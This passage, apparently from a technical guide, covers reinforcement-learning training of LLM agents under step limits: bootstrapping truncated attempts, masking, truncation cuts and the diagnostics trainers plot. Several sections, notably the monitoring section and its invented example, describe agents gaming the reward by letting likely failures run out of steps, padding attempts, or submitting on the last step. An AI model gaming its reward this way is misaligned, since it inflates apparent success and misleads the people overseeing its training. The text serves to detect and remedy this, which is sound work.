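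Loops are a particular danger when there is no discounting. If an agent repeats a command, gets no reward and returns to nearly the same situation, the critic's target for that situation is $\gamma V$, where $V$ is its current prediction. When $\gamma$ is below 1, training gradually lowers the prediction toward 0, the only value that satisfies $V = \gamma V$. But any prediction satisfies it when $\gamma = 1$, so a critic that wrongly gives a looping agent a 70% chance of success could keep doing so, and the agent would get credit for reaching the limit.

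Many agents face a mixture of the two cases. Tang and colleagues trained with 60 steps and evaluated with 150, so the right value at the training cutoff would be the chance of success with 90 more steps. Estimating this requires bootstrapping and a critic conditioned on how much of the longer budget remains.

Bootstrapping at time limits is now common in some areas of reinforcement learning. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard for methods that learn from stored experience, and *T2SPO* (2026) uses it in a version of PPO for language-model agents. However, *rl-triton* (2026), a paper on code for computing advantages quickly, points out that the next value stored after a truncated episode belongs to the start of the next episode. The trainer has to supply the value of the state where the episode was cut off separately,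 or the code may bootstrap from an unrelated task.

### Why GRPO can't bootstrap

GRPO has no critic, so it has no prediction of how an attempt will turn out from step 100. Its group baseline estimates how often attempts succeed from the start of the task, so it is the same whether the agent is about to submit a correct patch or is stuck in a loop.

A trainer could still assign the truncated attempts the average reward of the completed ones. In the running example, that average is 0.6. If attempts 6, 7 and 8 receive 0.6, the group mean stays at 0.6 and those three attempts have advantages of zero. The correct submissions have advantages of +0.4 and the wrong ones −0.6. The trainer would get the same advantages by masking the truncated attempts before computing the baseline.

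Masking truncated attempts before computing the baseline is equivalent to assuming that each would have done as well as the average completed attempt. This is probably too generous for attempts at the same task, since an agent that has used all its steps is more likely to be stuck. Masking after computing the baseline removes the same attempts from the update but doesn't correspond to any single assumption about how they would have ended.

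Without a critic, the trainer can estimate an interrupted attempt's chance of success by letting the agent continue from the cutoff several times. Two successes in four continuations would give an estimate of 0.5. But this uses steps that the limit was meant to save, and the trainer has to restore the agent's files and running programs for each continuation.

### Learning from unfinished responses

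*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Fan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses a critic to train a model on responses it hasn't finished writing. Like *APRIL*, the pausing system described earlier, the method is meant to save time on mathematics problems.

The model could write up to 24,000 tokens per response, but generation paused after every 8,000. New problems replaced finished responses in the batch, while unfinished responses continued in the next round. The policy learned from the tokens it had just written, even if the response was incomplete or began with text from an older version of the model. *APRIL*, by contrast, trains on a response only after it is finished.

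To compute advantages for an unfinished response of $l$ tokens, Fan and colleagues assumed that one more token would barely change its prospects:

$$V(s_l) = V(s_{l-1}).$$

When an episode is cut off, the advantage estimate bootstraps from the critic's most recent available prediction. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, an error 100 tokens later has a weight of only about 0.6% in a token's advantage. The cutoff and the final reward therefore have almost no direct effect on the early part of an 8,000-token stretch, so credit there depends heavily on the critic.

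For this reason, Fan and colleagues trained the critic only on finished responses, using the rewards those responses received. Training it on its own predictions for unfinished responses could have reinforced its errors. They also suggest leaving the newest tokens of an unfinished response out of the policy update, because their advantages are the noisiest. *Partial advantage estimator for proximal policy optimization* (2023) had already proposed discarding some of the estimates from an interrupted episode, though to reduce bias.

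The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024. All the models started from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero training | 47% |
| DAPO | 50% |
| GePPO, a PPO variant that reuses older data | 50% |
| PPO-EWMA, a PPO variant for delayed updates | 52% |
| VAPO | 60% |
| Truncated PPO | 62% |

The two-point lead over VAPO is less than one problem out of 30, so the time saved is a stronger result. Fan and colleagues report that their method matched PPO with 20,000-token responses 2.5 times faster, close to the threefold speedup they expected from generating a third of the maximum length in each round. It also converged in 6,720 training steps, compared with 11,200 for PPO-EWMA. Responses ended up longer than with ordinary PPO, so the frequent cutoffs don't seem to have taught the model to stop early.

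These cutoffs were only temporary, however, and most responses could eventually finish and give the critic a real outcome. An attempt that reaches an agent's step limit never finishes, and a critic that learns nothing from such attempts may overestimate their value. In the EasyPPO experiments, training was more stable when the critic also learned from truncated responses.

The assumption about the next token is also weaker for agents. One more token rarely changes a mathematical argument's chance of success, but the result of a test run can change an agent's from 30% to 90%. A trainer who adapts the method should therefore take the critic's prediction after the environment has returned its output.

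### Cutting an attempt when it stops making progress

Bootstrapping at step 100 doesn't give the first 30 steps of attempt 7 credit for finding the bug. Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 at the start, 0.7 when the agent finds the bug and 0.1 after 70 steps of looping. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the first step's advantage depends on the value at the step where the attempt ends.

| Treatment of attempt 7 | Advantage of the first step |
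|---|---|
| Failure at step 100 | −0.4 |
| Bootstrapping at step 100 | −0.3 |
| Cut at step 30, with bootstrapping | +0.3 |
| Cut at step 30, scored as a failure | −0.4 |

*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed T³, a method that cuts training attempts at the point where the agent loses track of the problem. It applies to tasks in which an agent asks questions to find hidden information, such as a secret number.

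They define the agent's belief as the probability it gives to each possible answer, and assume that the agent makes larger mistakes in updating this belief the further it is from the truth. Beyond some point, these mistakes outweigh what the agent learns from new replies to its questions, and it stops making progress on average, which they call a belief trap. If the critic's predictions follow the agent's belief in the true answer, the predictions keep falling while the agent is trapped. The advantage of an early step includes the critic's later prediction errors, so this decline lowers the credit for good questions asked before the trap.

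Zou and colleagues go further and argue that a long enough tail can make the expected advantage of an early step negative. Suppose the step comes $\Delta$ steps before the trap, the tail has $L$ steps, and the critic's prediction falls by at least $d$ per step in the trap. When $\gamma\lambda$ is close to 1, their condition is

$$d > \frac{\Delta}{L}.$$

But their proof also assumes that predictions lie between 0 and 1. The total fall, $dL$, therefore can't exceed 1, while $\Delta$ is at least 1, so the condition can never hold. This problem doesn't affect their weaker result, that the tail lowers the expected advantage of earlier steps by at least about $dL$ compared with an estimate that stops at the trap.

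In failed attempts by a trained PPO agent, the average advantage of the first 500 tokens was higher when the system cut attempts off at the suspected trap. Without the cut, raising the limit from six to 15 turns lowered this average further.

An agent's belief can't be observed directly, so Zou and colleagues used a different warning sign for each task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO, GRPO and GSPO, a GRPO variant that clips probability ratios for whole responses instead of single tokens. The table gives scores out of 100 without and with the cuts.

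| Task | The system cuts an attempt when | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a number | A guess contradicts earlier feedback | 91.6 → 94.0 | 61.3 → 91.4 | 96.1 → 99.7 |
| Explain a strange story | Five answers in a row are "unknown" | 28.8 → 36.9 | 36.5 → 39.5 | 36.6 → 37.0 |
| Identify hidden circuits | Three turns in a row rule out no candidates | 61.7 → 77.8 | 79.3 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
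| Estimate a user's tastes | The estimate gets worse twice in a row | 42.0 → 49.0 | 51.7 → 52.3 | 59.0 → 62.0 |
| Recommend a movie | The estimate gets worse twice in a row | 24.3 → 38.0 | 12.0 → 32.7 | 14.7 → 55.7 |

All 15 scores improved, but the smallest gains could easily be noise because the test sets had only 100 to 382 problems. Training also became more stable and used up to 34% fewer tokens.

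The theory can't explain all of these gains. In GRPO, every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so cutting a failed attempt short and scoring it as a failure doesn't improve the credit given to its early steps. The version of GRPO that Zou and colleagues describe also divides each attempt's loss by its length, so removing half the tokens from a failure would double the penalty on each remaining token. GRPO may have benefited because the cuts removed useless text and turned stalling into a quick failure, even for agents that might have recovered.

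Cutting attempts at random sometimes helped too. On the circuit task, a 10% chance of ending the attempt at each step raised PPO's score from 61.7 to 69.0, but a 20% chance lowered it to 57.5 and a 50% chance to 13.2. On the taste-estimation task, chances of 20% and 50% raised the score slightly, from 42.0 to 43.3 and 44.7, while an 80% chance lowered it to 39.0. Some of the benefit of T³ on these tasks may therefore have come simply from shorter attempts.

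The warning sign for the two movie tasks compares the agent's estimate with the user's true tastes, which a trainer often won't know. Zou and colleagues therefore tried cutting attempts off when the agent's own estimate stopped changing. Depending on the threshold, the score for estimating tastes was 44.3 to 50.7, compared with 49.0 for the rule that used the true answer. A coding agent might need a different sign, such as repeated commands or repeated failures of the same test. But a programmer can run the same test many times while making progress, so a rule based on repetition would sometimes cut off useful work.

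Zou and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes on the circuit and taste-estimation tasks. They took successful attempts by a fixed PPO agent with a 10-turn limit and cut a random share of them at turn three. The average advantage of the early exploratory steps fell as they cut more attempts. This is expected because replacing a final reward of 1 with 0 takes credit away from every step that led to it. They didn't train an agent on these wrongly cut attempts, so the test shows damage to the training signal but not how much performance would suffer.

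An ordinary step limit causes the same kind of error whenever it cuts off an attempt that would have succeeded. Bootstrapping would reduce the error if the critic assigned a high value to the state where the attempt was cut off.

### Masking single steps

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching for several pieces of information. The agents sometimes kept searching after they had enough evidence, and the final reward reinforced the extra searches along with the useful ones. Their paper, *BranPO*, masks only the steps that turned out to be unnecessary and keeps the rest of the trajectory in the update.

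To find redundant steps, the system looks at correct attempts that took longer than the average correct attempt at the same question. It has the agent continue again from its second-to-last response. If the new continuation reaches a correct answer in fewer steps, the extra step in the original attempt was redundant. The trainer sets that step's advantage to zero, so the agent isn't penalized for the extra search, and adds the shorter continuation to the training data as an example of finishing without it.

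The table shows the results when Zhao and colleagues removed this masking from their method. They tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct after the first stage of training, which allowed four steps per attempt. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer on three sets of questions.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.4 | 59.8 | 34.5 | 54.6 |
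| Without step masking | 68.2 | 60.0 | 33.0 | 53.7 |

Without step masking, the average fell by 0.9 points, but the score on HotpotQA rose slightly. Each version has only one result, so this is modest evidence that the masking helps. The attempts were also very short, which left little room for redundant work.

The rest of BranPO assigns separate credit to the beginning and end of an attempt. It returns to a late point in the attempt and samples new continuations until it finds one with the opposite outcome. The shared beginning receives the average reward of the continuations, and each ending receives its own reward. An early search can then get some credit even if the original attempt failed.

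The system discards continuations with the same outcome as the original, so this average is a biased estimate of the agent's chance of success. One success found after several failures still gives the beginning a reward of 0.5. A trainer who wanted to use continuations in place of a critic's prediction would have to keep all of them.

The complete method also did better than GRPO on longer tasks. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores with a limit of 50 steps, it succeeded 93.6% of the time, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. To save compute, Zhao and colleagues divided each attempt into four segments and returned only to the boundaries between them. They didn't test step masking separately in ALFWorld, so the gain may have come entirely from the new continuations.

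Masking single steps could also help with accidental passes, such as the earlier version of attempt 6 in which the agent fixed the bug by step 10 but kept editing. If the system had saved the code after every step, the trainer could run the tests on each version, reinforce the first 10 steps and mask the rest. This wouldn't teach the agent to submit, because the attempt contains no submission. To teach that, the trainer would have to return to step 10, as in BranPO, and sample a continuation in which the agent submits the patch.

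## Checking a training run for exploitation of the limit

Reward can rise during training even if the agent isn't solving more tasks. If truncated attempts are masked, for example, the agent can raise its average reward by running out of steps on tasks it would probably fail. A trainer can catch this by plotting a few measures during the run, then testing the agent at several step limits.

### What to plot

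| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Truncation rate | Truncated attempts as a share of all attempts, with separate curves for the step limit, the token limit and timeouts |
| Success over all attempts | Correct submissions as a share of all attempts |
| Success among completed attempts | Correct submissions as a share of all submissions |
| Usable groups | Groups with at least one nonzero advantage after masking |
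| Steps per attempt | The average and the longest tenth, separately for correct, wrong and truncated attempts |
| Voluntary submission rate | Attempts that the agent submitted as a share of all attempts, with the step at which it submitted |

The truncation rate and the two success rates should be plotted side by side, as Zhou and colleagues did for PPO. Truncated attempts should count as zero in the overall success curve, even if the trainer masks them or gives them partial credit. Otherwise, changing the training rule would move the curve even if the agent hadn't changed.

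The curves should also show plain success rates. *Training Metrics*, a documentation page for RLinf, another training library, recommends this and warns that RLinf's logged step reward is hard to interpret because the software divides it by episode length, so a correct patch at step 100 counts half as much as one at step 50.

Swift logs the share of samples whose groups are unusable because their rewards have no spread. According to verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for training image generators, a share that stays above 0.5 suggests that rewards have stopped varying or that the tasks are badly matched to the model. This threshold is only a rough guide for agents, because Tang and colleagues' coding runs exceeded it even with the better of their two methods. A fall in the average reward spread within groups can give an earlier warning.

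It also helps to run the tests on the patches that truncated attempts leave behind, even if the results don't affect the reward. This shows whether the agent is failing to solve tasks or only failing to submit its solutions.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. The agent has 100 steps per attempt, and the trainer masks truncated attempts before computing the baseline. Each column covers the same 10 tasks, with 10 attempts at each.

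| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted, correct | 36 | 28 |
| Submitted, wrong | 44 | 12 |
| Stopped by the step limit | 12 | 52 |
| Stopped by the token limit or a timeout | 8 | 8 |
| **Success among completed attempts** | **45%** | **70%** |
| **Success over all attempts** | **36%** | **28%** |
| Voluntary submission rate | 80% | 40% |
| Average steps per attempt | 58 | 78 |
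| Usable groups | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Truncated attempts with a passing patch | 4 | 12 |

A trainer who looked only at completed attempts would see a large improvement, but the agent now submits eight fewer correct patches. It hasn't become better or worse at fixing bugs, since it wrote 40 passing patches at both stages (last row). Of the 40 additional truncated attempts, 32 had failing patches and eight had passing ones, so the agent has mostly learned to withhold failing patches.

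The fall in overall success is the harmful change and also the hardest to detect. If the attempts were independent, it would be only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The misleading rise in success among completed attempts would be about 2.7 standard errors, and the rise in truncation more than six, so the truncation rate gives the clearest early warning. The trainer would need about 270 attempts at each stage for the fall in success to reach two standard errors, and more than 10 tasks to draw conclusions about other tasks.

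### Signs of other problems

If a penalty makes the agent submit too early, fewer attempts are truncated and submissions come at earlier steps, but the success rate among completed attempts also falls. Overall success may still rise for a while because more attempts finish, as happened in Skywork's main run.

If the reward favors staying until the limit, the agent takes more steps per attempt without a matching rise in success. The submission rate can stay high, because the agent may submit on the last allowed step. A plot of submission times would show this as a spike just before the limit.

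A flat reward with few usable groups can mean the mask is removing most of the data, as in Verma's run. But if few attempts are truncated, the mask can't be responsible, and the tasks are more likely to be too easy or too hard. If timeouts increase while attempts take no more steps than before, slow machines are a more likely cause than a change in the agent's strategy.

### Testing at several limits

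The trainer should test the agent on held-out tasks at several step limits, including the one it will have when deployed, because training curves can't show how it would perform under a limit other than the one used in training. Truncated attempts should count as failures, unless the deployed system will submit unfinished work automatically.

If the agent doesn't know its limit, one set of attempts at the highest limit is enough to measure success at the lower limits too. An attempt counts as a success at a limit of 50 if the agent submitted a correct patch by step 50. But an agent that sees a countdown may work differently under each limit, so it needs a separate set of attempts at each one.

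For example, the *SWE-Master* test mentioned earlier changed only the turn limit, from 25 to 150, and kept the context at 128K tokens. Success rates flattened beyond 125 turns for both the starting model and the trained model, and the trained model consistently did better.

Without this test, the trained model's attempts might have looked suspicious, because they most often ended close to the limit of 150 turns, whereas the starting model tended to submit earlier. Longer attempts also succeeded less often. But the trained model resolved more issues, which it wouldn't have done if it had only learned to use up its turns. It also ran commands and edited files more often, which fits what *SWE-Master* suggests, that it was doing more testing and debugging.

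The flattening doesn't prove that 125 turns are enough, because some of the longest attempts may have run out of tokens before they ran out of turns. The context grows as the agent works, and the trained model read an average of about 50,000 tokens per turn. The description of the evaluation also leaves out whether a patch counted if the agent hadn't submitted it. If unsubmitted patches counted, the results at low limits are better than they would be if truncated attempts were counted as failures.

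### When the benefit of training depends on the limit

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested models under different turn limits before and after reinforcement learning. They gave each model eight attempts at every task and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. In training, attempts that ran out of turns received zero reward.

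The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved before and after training with GRPO. The tasks were crossing a grid with holes (FrozenLake), writing programs and revising them after tests (DeepCoder-MT), using software tools (BFCL) and querying databases (InterCode-SQL).

| Task | Full limit | A quarter of the limit, before → after | The full limit, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 70 turns | 30.3% → 28.7% | 61.6% → 72.4% |
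| DeepCoder-MT | 10 turns | 34.0% → 29.2% | 48.3% → 59.0% |
| BFCL | 24 turns | 3.0% → 2.5% | 26.4% → 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 turns | 23.1% → 23.1% | 33.5% → 46.0% |

Training helped on all four tasks at the full limit but on none of them at a quarter of it. The agents could see how many turns remained, so the lack of improvement wasn't due to their being unaware of the tighter limit. At least some of the tasks were still solvable within it. Zhu and colleagues calculated the shortest route across each FrozenLake grid and found plenty of room for improvement, and one correct turn is enough to solve the programming and database tasks.

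One study put a trained and an untrained model in the same intermediate situations and compared their next actions to find out what training had changed. On the programming task, the trained model's action was better than the untrained model's in only 46.8% of situations, but this rose to 67.3% after a smaller model was used to introduce an error into the code. When the models continued from such errors, the trained one solved 38.5% of the programming tasks and the untrained one 22.9%. The errors were artificial, but the results suggest that much of the benefit of training came from recovering after mistakes. Recovery takes extra turns, so a tight step limit can hide this benefit.

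The researchers' remedy, BudgetMix, draws a limit for each group at random, from 10% to 100% of the maximum, but otherwise trains the agent in the same way. Averaged over three algorithms, two model sizes and all four tasks, it raised success by 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the limit and by just over one point at the full limit.

These scores may overstate how useful the agents would be to someone who runs them once. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. A trainer should therefore also report the success rate per attempt.

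### Why long attempts aren't proof of exploitation

An agent's attempts can get longer because it is learning to recover from errors or because it is stuck. *T²PO* reports that the baseline agent often fell into repetitive loops that made its attempts longer, and that its performance partly collapsed after improving early in training. Comparing success at equal numbers of tokens or steps helps distinguish the two cases.

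Average length can rise when the agent hasn't changed. If the trainer replaces groups in which every attempt succeeded, harder tasks, which usually take longer, make up more of each batch. Measuring length on a fixed set of test tasks avoids this problem.

An agent can waste steps without exploiting the limit. *SWE-Master*'s developers later gave the trained agent better tools for navigating code and trained it on examples of their use. Its average attempt fell from 111 turns to 92, while its success rate barely changed (61.4% to 61.0%). The agent evidently hadn't needed all of its earlier turns, but it may have spent the extra ones on clumsy searches rather than on waiting for the limit.

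The evidence of exploitation would be stronger if the agent increasingly repeated commands without learning anything new, or kept working after its own tests passed. To show that the reward rule caused this behavior, the trainer would still need to change the rule and train again.

### A fair comparison of masking and scoring

Four runs would separate the effects of the reward and the mask, which *SWE-Master* changed together, and also test the choice of baseline.

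| Run | Reward for a truncated attempt | Included in the baseline? | Included in the policy update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as a failure | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Mask after the baseline | 0 | Yes | No |
| Mask before the baseline | None | No | No |
| Half credit | 0.5 if the patch passes, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes |

The run that counts truncated attempts as failures and the run that masks them after computing the baseline differ only in the mask. The two masked runs differ only in the baseline. Comparing the run that gives truncated attempts half credit with the run that counts them as failures shows the effect of partial credit.

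All four runs should start from the same checkpoint, use the same tasks and limits, and treat infrastructure failures identically. They should divide the loss by the same number of attempts, so that the mask doesn't also change how much each completed attempt counts. The mask has to cover the same stop reasons, too. The rule in the *DeepSWE Preview* model card covers the context limit and timeouts as well as the step limit, so masking only the step limit would test a different rule.

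Each rule needs several runs with different random seeds, because some of Zhou and colleagues' repeated PPO runs collapsed and others didn't under the same rule. Even three runs may be too few, since a method that collapses half the time has a one in eight chance of completing all three without collapsing.

The runs also have to be long enough. In experiments on programming problems, Li and colleagues found that more masking brought performance to its first peak sooner, but less masking led to a higher one. Someone who stopped the comparison early could have picked the wrong rule. If one rule produces longer attempts, the trainer should compare the runs at equal compute as well as after equal numbers of updates.

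Finally, the trainer should choose a checkpoint from each run using validation tasks, then test it on separate tasks at the step limit the agent will have in use. Small differences in score may still be noise. Yang and colleagues found that repeated evaluations of the same checkpoint could differ by about three tasks out of 89, or more than three percentage points. Repeating the evaluation reduces this noise, but only more training runs can show how much the results depend on the seed.

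### Symptoms and first remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Success rises among completed attempts but not overall, while truncation increases | The mask lets the agent avoid likely failures by running out of steps | Include truncated attempts in the baseline as zeros, and remove the mask if truncation keeps rising |
| Truncation falls, submissions come earlier and more of them are wrong | The penalty for truncation or length is too strong | Reduce the penalty |
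| Submissions cluster on the last allowed step | The agent has learned to work to a fixed limit | Vary the limit during training |
| Reward is flat, truncation is high and few groups are usable | The limit is too low, and the mask removes most of the data | Raise the limit |
| Many truncated attempts have passing patches | The agent doesn't recognize when its work is finished, or doesn't know the limit is close | Show the agent how many steps remain |
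| Timeouts increase but steps per attempt don't | Machines or commands have become slower | Check the timing logs before changing the reward |
| Attempts get longer, but success at equal numbers of steps doesn't improve | The agent is looping or padding its attempts | Read a sample of long attempts for repeated commands |
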